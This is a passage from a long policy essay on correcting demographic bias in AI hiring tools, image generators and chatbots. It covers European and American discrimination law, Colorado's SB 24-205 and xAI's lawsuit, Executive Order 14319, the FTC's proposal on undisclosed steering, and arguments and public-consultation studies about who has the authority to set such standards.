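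In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in any grade where women held fewer than half the posts, because that priority was absolute and unconditional. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia, which made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a qualified candidate of the under-represented sex to a better-qualified rival.

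A model that always puts the woman first when two scores are equal resembles Bremen's rule. The employer would come closer to *Marschall* if someone considered each man's circumstances and had a real possibility of changing the result. Adding five points to women's scores looks like the Swedish rule if the original scores were right. If the model had marked those women down by five points, the addition only shows who was better qualified. European courts, like American ones, would therefore need to know whether the correction fixes inaccurate scores or overrides accurate ones.

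Developers in Europe also face an earlier obstacle in getting the data. EU privacy law gives special protection to information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the companies that deploy them.

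The permission covers only the use of data. A developer may rely on it to find out whether a model scores one ethnic group too low, but it doesn't authorise an employer to prefer that group when hiring.

### Pictures and chat answers

These tests were built for decisions about jobs, contracts and university places, and most of them don't apply to an image generator that draws an imaginary doctor. The Constitution does not bind a private developer, and drawing a doctor isn't a hiring decision. Other statutes do cover private dealings. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on one of them, an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts, to block an investment fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women. But everyone who asks an image generator for a doctor receives the same service, whatever the race of the person in the picture. A chatbot's answer about the share of women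 among chief executives doesn't deny anyone a job, contract or university place either. Developers such as xAI also argue in court that a model's answers are protected speech.

Some of the judges' questions are useful even to a developer who faces no lawsuit. Google might have avoided Gemini's historical errors by asking how closely its adjustment fitted its purpose. But it makes little sense to require proof of a past wrong before a developer may vary the doctors in its pictures, since courts require that proof to protect people who would otherwise lose a place.

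## Government rules that require or restrict corrections

American discrimination law mostly regulates the employers, lenders and colleges that use a model. Since 2024, governments have also written rules for the companies that build models. In May 2024 Colorado enacted SB 24-205, which required developers and deployers to protect people from discrimination by AI systems. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies, through Executive Order 14319, not to buy language models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed to treat some undisclosed corrections as deception.

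Each rule has a different baseline, so a correction that one of them requires may break another.

| Rule | Baseline | What counts as a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 (since replaced) | Decisions free of unlawful discrimination | Using a model that unlawfully disfavours a group, whether or not anyone intended it |
| Executive Order 14319 | Truthful, nonpartisan answers | Untruthful answers, and ideological judgments that a developer builds in on purpose |
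| FTC proposal | What users asked for or would expect | Steering a model towards some other goal without telling them |

### Colorado's duty of care

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or substantially influence, decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex or another protected trait. Developers also had to tell their customers and the public how they dealt with those risks. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

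A company could test its own AI system for bias, or use a system to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", without either use counting as algorithmic discrimination.

Under this law, a developer could not assume that leaving a model uncorrected was safe. A company that learned its model marked down women's résumés had to address this, even if the pattern came entirely from old personnel files.

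The law had few enthusiastic defenders, even in Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and Attorney General Philip Weiser later called it "really problematic". The legislature postponed it until 30 June 2026. xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect.

xAI argues that the law violates its freedom of speech. Because of the value judgments that go into training, the company regards Grok's answers as its own expression. The law would make xAI distinguish between discrimination that Colorado dislikes and discrimination that it favours, then alter Grok to match. The company says this would force Grok to promote the state's views on racial justice, and the Supreme Court has held that a state may not make people express its preferred messages. xAI also objects that the law is vague, that it regulates business outside Colorado and that it denies equal protection.

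The speech argument is weakest for the decisions that the law covered. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argues that discrimination is conduct, even when somebody uses an AI model to carry it out. If a bank's system rejects a woman's loan application but would have approved the same application from a man, the harm is the refusal, whatever the system expressed. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2006 that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring is hardly a law about speech just because it forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

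xAI has a better point about general-purpose models. Personnel managers use Grok to screen résumés, mortgage brokers use it to process documents, and other people ask the same model about politics. Retraining Grok to score résumés differently might change its political answers too. But not every correction works that way. An employer could remove the names from résumés before Grok reads them, which would leave its answers to everyone else exactly as they were.

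### Does avoiding disparate impact compel discrimination?

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side. It brought two equal-protection counts, one challenging the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and the other challenging the exemption for diversity.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, an online record of the case, quotes the Department's reasoning for the first count. The Department argues that a system's outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and that companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until the differences disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this view, the state is making companies sort people by race, which would trigger strict scrutiny.

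The argument doesn't account for the word "unlawful" in the statute's definition. A disparate impact is unlawful only if the company can't adequately justify the practice behind it, so a difference between groups is not enough to break the law.

One of the Department's own examples, a screening tool that disadvantages white applicants, helps to test the claim. Suppose the tool passes 45 of 100 Black applicants but only 30 of 100 white ones. If the difference arises because the tool requires a licence that the job needs, the impact is lawful and the employer has nothing to correct. If it arises because the tool gives credit for living in certain neighbourhoods, which has no bearing on the work, the employer can drop that input and rescore everyone without using anybody's race. If it arises because the tool takes points off for names that are more common among white people, the employer has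 to remove that penalty, which restores equal treatment.

The employer doesn't need a separate cutoff for each race in any of these cases. Setting separate cutoffs just to equalise the numbers would usually be disparate treatment, which is also unlawful and so falls within Colorado's definition. The duty to fix the tool protects white applicants here, which counts against the view that the duty itself favours other groups.

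The Department still has an argument about incentives, because employers might find it cheaper to equalize outcomes across groups than to defend a disparity. They often can't tell in advance whether a court would accept their justification, and the attorney general could begin an investigation before any court had found a disparity unlawful. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same worry about federal law in *Ricci*, warning that disparate-impact rules place "a racial thumb on the scales".

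This worry is reasonable, but it applies to all disparate-impact law, including the part of Title VII that Congress wrote in 1991. A court that accepted it against Colorado would struggle to explain why the federal statute should survive. Colorado's law also required only reasonable care. An employer that had investigated the gap, found a job-related cause and kept a record would have had a good defence. The first count therefore shows a risk that nervous companies will overcorrect, but it doesn't show that the law compelled them to discriminate.

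### The exemption for diversity

The second count is stronger. The Justice Department describes the exemption as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms that advance diversity, and xAI says it promotes differential treatment that the state favours. Both descriptions leave out the exemption's words about expanding a pool. An employer that uses AI to find more places to advertise, so that more women apply, is expanding its pool of applicants, whereas one that adds points to women's scores is choosing among the applicants it already has.

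However, the definition covers only unlawful discrimination, and ordinary outreach is lawful, so an exemption that covered only ordinary outreach would have no effect. Courts prefer to read a law so that every part of it has some effect, which suggests that the exemption must excuse something that would otherwise be illegal. Colorado could reply that testing one's own system is lawful too, and that the legislature mentioned both activities only to reassure companies.

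The phrase "customer pool" is harder to defend. A lender that approved Black borrowers on easier terms could have said that it was expanding its customer pool. Federal law would still have forbidden this, because the exemption applied only to Colorado's statute, SB 24-205. But if the lender's argument had succeeded, the attorney general could have used that statute against a lender that favoured white borrowers but not against one that favoured Black borrowers. The legislature could have avoided the problem by limiting the exemption to advertising and recruitment.

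No court has considered any of these arguments. On 27 April 2026, at the parties' joint request, a magistrate judge suspended the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Weiser's office would hold a hearing on 26 October on rules for the new law.

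xAI has to request its injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. As of 16 November, the docket listed no such request. It also listed no filing in which Colorado defended the old law or the new one on the merits. xAI may need different arguments by then, since the definition and the exemption that it attacked belong to a law that Colorado has replaced.

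### What the federal government will buy

Executive Order 14319, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order's examples of past failures include an unnamed model that drew popes and Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex, as Gemini had done.

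In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-26-04, which explains how agencies should apply the principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more detail can ask about post-training, system prompts, tests for bias, and changes made by other companies. The order tells the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays to take the model out of service.

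Few people would object to truth-seeking, which can require corrections as well as forbid them. For example, a model that tells users nearly all American teachers are women needs correcting, because only 74% are.

The neutrality principle treats corrections less evenly because it covers only what developers do intentionally. Suppose a model asked for a story about a teacher makes the teacher a woman 95 times out of 100. A developer who leaves this alone has not intentionally built in a judgment. One who lowers the figure to 74 has acted intentionally but can defend the change as more accurate, and one who lowers it to 50 may have to convince an agency that the change isn't ideological. A story doesn't state a fact about teachers in general, so the truth-seeking principle may not apply to any of the three. Under the neutrality principle, developers may therefore have to justify changing a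 learned pattern but not leaving it in place, however inaccurate it is.

The order also names just one ideology, DEI, which it associates with "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". This list mixes different kinds of things. Critical race theory is a school of legal thought that people can accept or reject, but whether employers treat people differently without meaning to is partly a factual question. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. A truthful model should report this result, along with the debate over its causes and over later studies. If a vendor trained its model to avoid the subject because "unconscious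 bias" is on the list, it would break the order's first principle while trying to satisfy the second.

A defender of the order can argue that the words "such as" introduce examples and don't limit the rule to them. A school rule against weapons "such as knives" also forbids guns, and lawmakers often mention the problem that prompted them to act. This defence is fair if agencies are just as quick to reject a model with a conservative slant. But vendors have to guess what an agency will look for, and the order's examples all come from one side. If a later president issued an order with the same two principles against "ideological dogmas such as colour-blindness", this order's supporters would probably not accept it as neutral.

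The order is therefore not neutral in what it singles out, though it may well be lawful. Three advocacy groups that strongly oppose the FTC's proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accept in their joint filing, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), that the government can generally choose what speech it endorses through its purchases. An agency may buy a model with a point of view, just as it may print leaflets with one. Colorado's exemption has a similar flaw in the opposite direction, because it singles out one political aim to excuse.

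### Undisclosed steering as deception

Executive Order 14319 applied only to federal purchases and stated that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 went beyond federal purchases by creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it claimed might "force AI models to produce false results". It also directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deception could override state laws that require companies to change a model's "truthful outputs".

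The phrase "false results" implies that reducing a disparity makes a model less truthful. It can, for example if a lender lowers one group's predicted default rate without evidence that the prediction was wrong. But the lender could instead keep the predictions and change its rule for granting loans, which would not make any output false. And if the model had scored people lower because of their names, correcting that would make the results more accurate.

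The FTC published its answer as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies have told people, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems faithfully and accurately do what users ask.
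2. Users therefore expect a system to aim at truthful answers.
3. A company that steers its system towards a goal that users neither requested nor would expect, without telling them, may mislead them.
4. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.
5. Complying with a state law is no excuse, and federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

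The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Under the proposal, hallucinations (false statements that models produce by accident) are not deceptive in themselves, but a company could still get into trouble for understating how often they occur.

A company can avoid the problem through disclosure. According to a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it is putting other goals ahead of the ones users expect. A sentence in the terms of service might not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, by the law firm BCLP, says that the proposal emphasises disclosure rather than banning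 any conduct outright, and that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues.

The FTC's example is an easy case, much like an AI model answering 50% when asked what share of American chief executives are women. The proposal is much less clear about requests that have no correct answer. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor may expect a typical doctor, a variety of doctors, or just a person in a white coat. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes a passage in which the FTC treats truth and accuracy as "implicit objectives" of people's requests. That description fits the question about chief executives better than the request for a picture. The FTC could survey users about what they expect, but their expectations may differ and will change as they learn how image generators work.

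The proposal also has trouble with hiring tools. Suppose two companies train similar tools on prejudiced supervisors' ratings, and both tools score women five points too low. One company tests its tool, finds the penalty and retrains the tool to remove it. The other never checks. The first company has steered its model, but towards the accurate predictions that employers wanted, so on a sensible reading it has deceived nobody. The second company has not steered its model, and the tool's error looks more like a hallucination. Unless that company advertised the tool as fair or accurate, it may have nothing to disclose, although its customers are getting worse predictions.

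The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. This overstates the proposal, which is about undisclosed goals. But the FTC does suggest that companies trying to avoid liability under Colorado's law may steer their models away from what users want. It doesn't distinguish this from correcting a measured error, so a cautious company could conclude that it is safest not to look for bias.

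### A government standard of accuracy

The strongest objections to the proposal concern free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that there is no "unaltered" model for developers to restore, and they cite much the same training choices that xAI described when it sued Colorado. Both filings rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects social media companies' choices about what to display. If that reasoning stops a state from regulating a chatbot's answers to reduce discrimination, it would seem to also stop a federal agency from regulating them to reduce "equity".

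The three groups ask readers to imagine an agency applying the same policy to newspapers. The agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Most Americans would regard that as censorship. The groups add that a later FTC could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science, vaccines or American history.

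The groups also think that accuracy means less as tasks become more open-ended. Accuracy is easy to define for a program that diagnoses a disease, because doctors can find out whether the patient had it. It is harder to define for a program that evaluates job applicants, and the groups call it "incoherent" for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. This last claim goes too far, because although nobody can say whether a chatbot's choice of tone is accurate, anyone can ask it factual questions and count the correct answers.

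The newspaper comparison works well for a chatbot that discusses politics but badly for a hiring tool. An employer buys a hiring tool for its predictions of job performance, not for the vendor's opinions. If the vendor secretly adds points for one sex, the employer has an ordinary complaint about a defective product. The three groups accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. A narrower proposal, limited to factual answers and tools sold for making decisions, would keep most of the FTC's persuasive reasoning and avoid many of these objections.

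Opposition has also come from people who dislike state regulation. In *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if that one still burdens innovation and expression. According to CyberScoop, the International Center for Law and Economics complained that the proposal offers companies little practical guidance. But America First Legal, a conservative group, wants the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full" because it believes OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models to present progressive values as neutral.

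The commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the proposal, and the public had until 31 July 2026 to comment. The FTC said the comments would help it write a final policy. The Federal Register's entry, last updated on 31 August, still described the document as a proposal. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the original rules, which were part of the proposal's target, before the proposal came out. But the FTC contends that the revised law raises similar concerns, because a developer might still be liable when its customers discriminate.

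### What disclosure can settle

These rules differ on which corrections are good, but all rely on disclosure. Colorado's original law required developers to publish how they dealt with discrimination. Executive Order 14319 lets a vendor keep an ideological judgment in its model if users can easily find out about it. The FTC would let a company steer its model if it told people clearly enough.

This agreement makes sense because disclosure lets users allow for a correction or choose another product, and lets outsiders check whether it does what the developer intended. Hiding a correction removes those options even if the correction is otherwise justified, so disclosure is a reasonable condition for any correction that users would not expect.

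How much disclosure helps users depends on what the developer discloses. Users learn almost nothing from "We aim for fair and inclusive results." A more useful notice would be "If you don't specify a sex, half of the doctors in our pictures are women. In your country, 40% of doctors are women." A user who reads this knows the size and direction of the change and won't assume the pictures show the real proportion of women among doctors.

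A specific notice is also easier to reconcile with freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. The share of women in a set of pictures is that kind of information, but a label saying that the developer pursues an ideological goal is an accusation.

Developers would still disagree about where to put the notice. xAI publishes its instructions for Grok on a public website for programmers, but most people who use the Grok app will probably never read them there. Under the FTC's proposal, publishing them there might not count as disclosure to those users.

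Disclosure is much less useful to people who didn't choose the model. If a vendor tells an employer that its hiring tool favours women, the employer knows what it is buying, but a man who is ranked too low because of that preference still doesn't get an interview. Arnold & Porter note that, under the proposal, companies may also have to disclose this to the people they use the system on, such as employees. The man might then learn why he was rejected, which would help him to sue, but the notice wouldn't change whether the preference was lawful or fair.

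Developers also can't disclose what they don't know, and a simple test would have missed the preferences that Karvonen and Marks found in hiring models. If a rule covers only intentional steering, a company can comply by never testing its model. A better rule would require companies to test for important patterns and publish the results, whether or not they have made a correction.

Such a rule would also remove a misleading impression. Suppose one image generator shows women as 50% of doctors and carries a notice, while another shows them as 15% and carries none. Users may assume the second is neutral, although it is much further from the real figure of 40%.

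Even with full disclosure, people can disagree about whether 50% is a good target. The disagreement may not matter much if they can easily switch to a generator with a different target. It matters more when an employer, a school or a government agency has chosen the model for them.

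## Who may set the standard

Suppose a company decides that half the doctors its image generator draws will be women, says so openly and has good reasons. A user could accept every reason and still ask why this company gets to decide. Whether a correction is right is a separate question from whether the party making it had the standing to decide. A stranger has no standing to repaint your front door, even though he may pick a better colour than you would have. An elected school board can have every right to choose its hiring software and still choose badly.

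Political philosophers discuss standing as a question of legitimacy. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) describes the central question as why some people may hold power over others when all are free and equal. Philosophers long asked this mainly about governments, but the paper extends the question to private operators, whose automated systems now affect people's finances, careers, health care and education.

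### Justifying power to people who disagree

John Rawls gave the best-known modern answer in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. He thought that people in a free society will keep disagreeing about religion and morality even when they all reason well. He concluded that a government must justify its basic laws with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, rather than by appealing to one contested doctrine. Philosophers call this requirement public justification. Gerald Gaus later argued that each citizen needs a reason to accept the laws, but that these reasons can differ from person to person.

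Some corrections pass this test easily. If a hiring model marks résumés down for women's names, people who oppose all sorting by sex will want the penalty removed, and so will people who care mainly about the position of women. They don't similarly agree that half of all pictured chief executives should be women. Public justification can rule out some targets, but it doesn't determine a number. Critics complain that Rawls counted only "reasonable" people, meaning roughly those who already accept that citizens are free and equal. This matters less here because someone who wants 31% women and someone who wants 50% can both regard women as equals.

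In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) brought this way of thinking to AI. He argues that theorists' main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than true ones. He considers three ways to find fair principles: looking for values that different cultures already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's actual views, for instance by voting.

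Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling went further in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), arguing that developers should align models with principles that come out of a process that treats everyone's claims fairly. They object to the common formulas that a model should follow its user's intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, neither gives enough guidance when several parties have a stake, or takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. For example, job applicants may be entitled to a justification of a hiring model's behaviour even if it does exactly what the employer wants.

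However, some claims are stronger than others. The AI & Humanity Lab's talk abstract *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. An applicant who may lose an interview has a much stronger claim than a manager who would like a more varied shortlist, and both have stronger claims than someone who has an opinion about hiring but no stake in the decision.

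It isn't obvious that any of this binds a private company. Rawls was writing about a society's main political and economic institutions, and he let churches and clubs run themselves on their own doctrines. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that the demands of justice nonetheless apply to certain uses of AI, where systems have to meet a standard of public justification and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. This seems right for a model that decides who gets a loan, but less convincing for one that illustrates birthday cards.

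Seth Lazar calls computer systems "automatic authorities" when somebody uses them to exercise power over other people by determining what they may know, what they may have or what options they get. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that new power of this kind generally needs more than a good purpose. The right people must hold it, and they must use it through proper procedures. Ordinary competent members of the community must also be able to confirm both, so the people in power must be able to explain their decisions. Google's hidden adjustment to Gemini would have failed this last requirement even if every picture had been historically correct, because users couldn't tell who had decided what.

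### Does the number of users matter?

In 2023, DALL·E 2 had over 1.5 million users, who made more than two million pictures a day (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*). A default setting in a leading chatbot can now reach more than a billion people. Lazar, quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, says that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority".

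But a large audience doesn't by itself give someone power. A novelist with a billion readers wouldn't need anyone's permission to make every doctor in the book a woman, because the readers chose the book, know it is invented, and read other books too.

The share of women an image generator shows in a profession matters more when people have fewer other generators to use. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, and ten equally popular generators from different companies show shares spread evenly from 22% to 58%. A person who sees pictures from all ten gets roughly the right impression, although none of them shows exactly 40%. If the company at 58% supplies everyone, the whole country's impression is off by 18 points. Competition reduces the error only if the companies err in different directions, and the image generators in several audits mostly showed too many men.

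The talk on unequal claims argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. If employers that rent the same hiring model drew lots among applicants with nearly equal scores, at least they wouldn't all turn down the same person. So the need for authorisation grows with the number of people affected, but mainly where those people can't go elsewhere or don't know that anyone has made a choice.

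### Developers and the businesses that use their models

A developer has a good claim to set the standard. It built the model and paid for it, and someone has to choose a default before anyone uses it. Newspaper owners don't need their readers' permission to set an editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. Leaving the choice to competing companies also avoids giving any official the power to decide how everyone's chatbot should talk about race.

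But owning a product doesn't give the owner a say over the people others use it on. A woman rejected by a hiring model isn't the developer's customer and can't take her business elsewhere. *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (Blog of the APA, 2020) makes a similar point about Amazon, whose customers can complain or boycott but can't vote on what the company does. Someone who never uses Google still lives in a society where Google influences which ideas prevail. Competition is also weak where buyers can't judge what they are buying. For example, four pictures of doctors are too few to show whether an image generator usually depicts 40% or 50% of doctors as women.

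The business that deploys a model knows more than its developer about what the model is for. A school district that wants men to apply for preschool jobs, for example, knows why its recruitment poster should show men. Employment law also holds employers responsible for their hiring, and it makes sense for whoever is responsible for a decision to make it.

An employer's interests can conflict with those of applicants, who had no part in choosing the model. The employer saves money by not testing its software, but applicants are harmed if the software wrongly rejects them. Employers can legitimately choose among lawful aims, such as favouring experience over qualifications, but because of this conflict they shouldn't be the only judges of whether they treated applicants fairly.

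### The individual user

If users choose the standard themselves, nobody imposes it on them. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) describes a tool that showed users the make-up of a set of AI-generated images by sex, race and age, and let them ask for equal shares of each group, American demographics or a mix of their own. Its designers tested it with 18 users.

In one illustration, a user preparing a talk wants pictures of children in science and gets five boys. Choosing equal shares brings in girls but also turns one of the children into an older woman, because the tool equalises ages too. The user gets closer to the goal by equalising only sex and race and picking the ages separately. The example shows that people can handle such choices, but that an instruction to equalise has to specify which attributes it covers.

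A simpler way to choose a standard is to specify it in the request. Basu and colleagues had 540 people in 27 countries score generated pictures of ten common things, such as a house, a wedding and a kitchen, from 1 to 5 for how well they matched what the participants saw around them. The average score was 2.39 when the request named no country and 3.49 when it named the participant's country.

Naming the country raised the score in Japan from 1.95 to 3.55, but in the United States only from 3.35 to 3.54. Japanese users had to name their country to get pictures that matched their surroundings about as well as Americans' did by default. The image models are old, and the ratings don't show that people want pictures to match their surroundings. But the result illustrates why a right to change the default doesn't make the default harmless. Someone still has to choose the default, and people who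 don't think to change it will live with that choice.

User choice has a firmer limit when it affects other people. A hiring manager who sets a résumé tool to prefer men is also a user, but the manager's freedom to choose does not justify disadvantaging the women who apply.

### Legislatures and regulators

Of the candidates, only an elected legislature gives a vote to the applicants who lose as well as to the companies that gain. It can bind every employer at once, and voters can replace it if they dislike the result. This gives it a stronger claim to authority over decisions about jobs and loans than any company has.

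Elections don't stop a majority from writing its own ideology into the rules, though. Colorado's original law and the federal purchasing order singled out the political aims of opposite sides. The danger is greatest when a government regulates what a chatbot tells people about politics, because officials have an interest in the answers and voters need those answers to judge the officials. Another difficulty is that American rules could lead a company to change its model everywhere, including for users in India who never voted for an American politician.

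### Asking the public

A company can also ask the public directly, as Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did in 2023. Anthropic's staff had written the principles behind its chatbot, Claude. In its own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company acknowledges "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values". In the training method it used, a model picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a written principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices.

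For the public version described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. The participants were chosen to be representative by age, sex, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. They voted on rules for a chatbot and could add their own after at least 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

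The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

score = (share of A who agree) × (share of B who agree)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 95% of A but only 50% of B agree with a statement. The statement has 80% support overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. The researchers set the cutoff to get as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own list contained.

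The result was 75 principles, which shared about half their concepts with Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. It included principles that the model should treat everyone equally well and avoid racism and sexism. The organisers had started the process with some contentious examples, including that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should actively rectify historical injustices, but neither of these is among the 75. Participants also gave little support to a statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

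Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. On questions designed to tempt a model into stereotypes, like the one about the grandfather and the taxi, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Anthropic described the difference as "clear but small". The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. This is some evidence that consulting the public needn't make a model more prejudiced. But it doesn't show who has standing to set the standard, because the same 75 principles would have produced the same model whoever had written them.

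The case for letting the participants set the standard is that each had the same chance to propose statements and vote on them. But the organisers chose the population, removed some statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest. They considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI but chose a national sample. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that the result expresses the will of the American public.

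*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this approach more democratic but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The two-group score reduces that problem only for large groups. If disabled people made up 5% of each of the two groups, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

OpenAI ran a similar but more international exercise for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests and ranked four possible answers to each one. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic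 content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% depends on how the model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, postponed others and set some aside. Its internal reviewers made the final decisions, and the company didn't show participants the final proposals. The participants were advisers whom OpenAI could overrule, so their involvement doesn't give it a mandate. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its concerns, partly because it had automated much of the process of turning rankings into rules.

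Even if the public had a binding vote on the principles, others would still decide much about how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of training comparisons. The public's list includes principles that a model should be as objective as possible and that it should encourage acceptance of all kinds of people. One reader of those two principles would make pictures of doctors match the workforce, while another would show equal numbers. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that when people do the comparing, they have too much discretion and face too little scrutiny, which can give a false impression that a company has followed its principles.

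### What people want pictures to show

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked people what gender mix AI-generated pictures of particular groups should show, which a consultation on general rules can't establish. The 719 American participants, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity, first estimated how many out of ten people in various groups, including chief executives, firefighters, nurses and thieves, were men or women. Each then looked at 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one group, ranging from no women to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

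On average, people wanted something close to what they believed to be true. This held for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes. Individual answers varied more. In the table, the "commoner sex" is the sex that actually makes up most of the group.

| Mix the participant chose | All six groups | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the mix they believed to be real | 26% | 18% |
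| Between that mix and equal numbers | 24% | 43% |
| Equal numbers | 5% | 5% |
| A majority of the rarer sex | 12% | 16% |
| Even more of the commoner sex than they believed | 27% | 12% |
| Not classified | 6% | 6% |

Very few participants wanted equal numbers of men and women, which weakens the case of a developer who says that users want them. But the study's title oversimplifies the results for chief executives, where 64% of participants chose a picture with more women than they thought the job really had. Some of them may have misremembered their estimate by one person in ten, but the average shift was larger, from an estimate of 20% women to a preference for about 34%.

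A generator that matched the real figure of 31% would have come close to what these people wanted. If it had matched their beliefs instead, it would have shown fewer women than the real figure and fewer than they wanted. Richter and colleagues looked only at sex, tested only Americans, and did not tell them the true figures before asking what they preferred.

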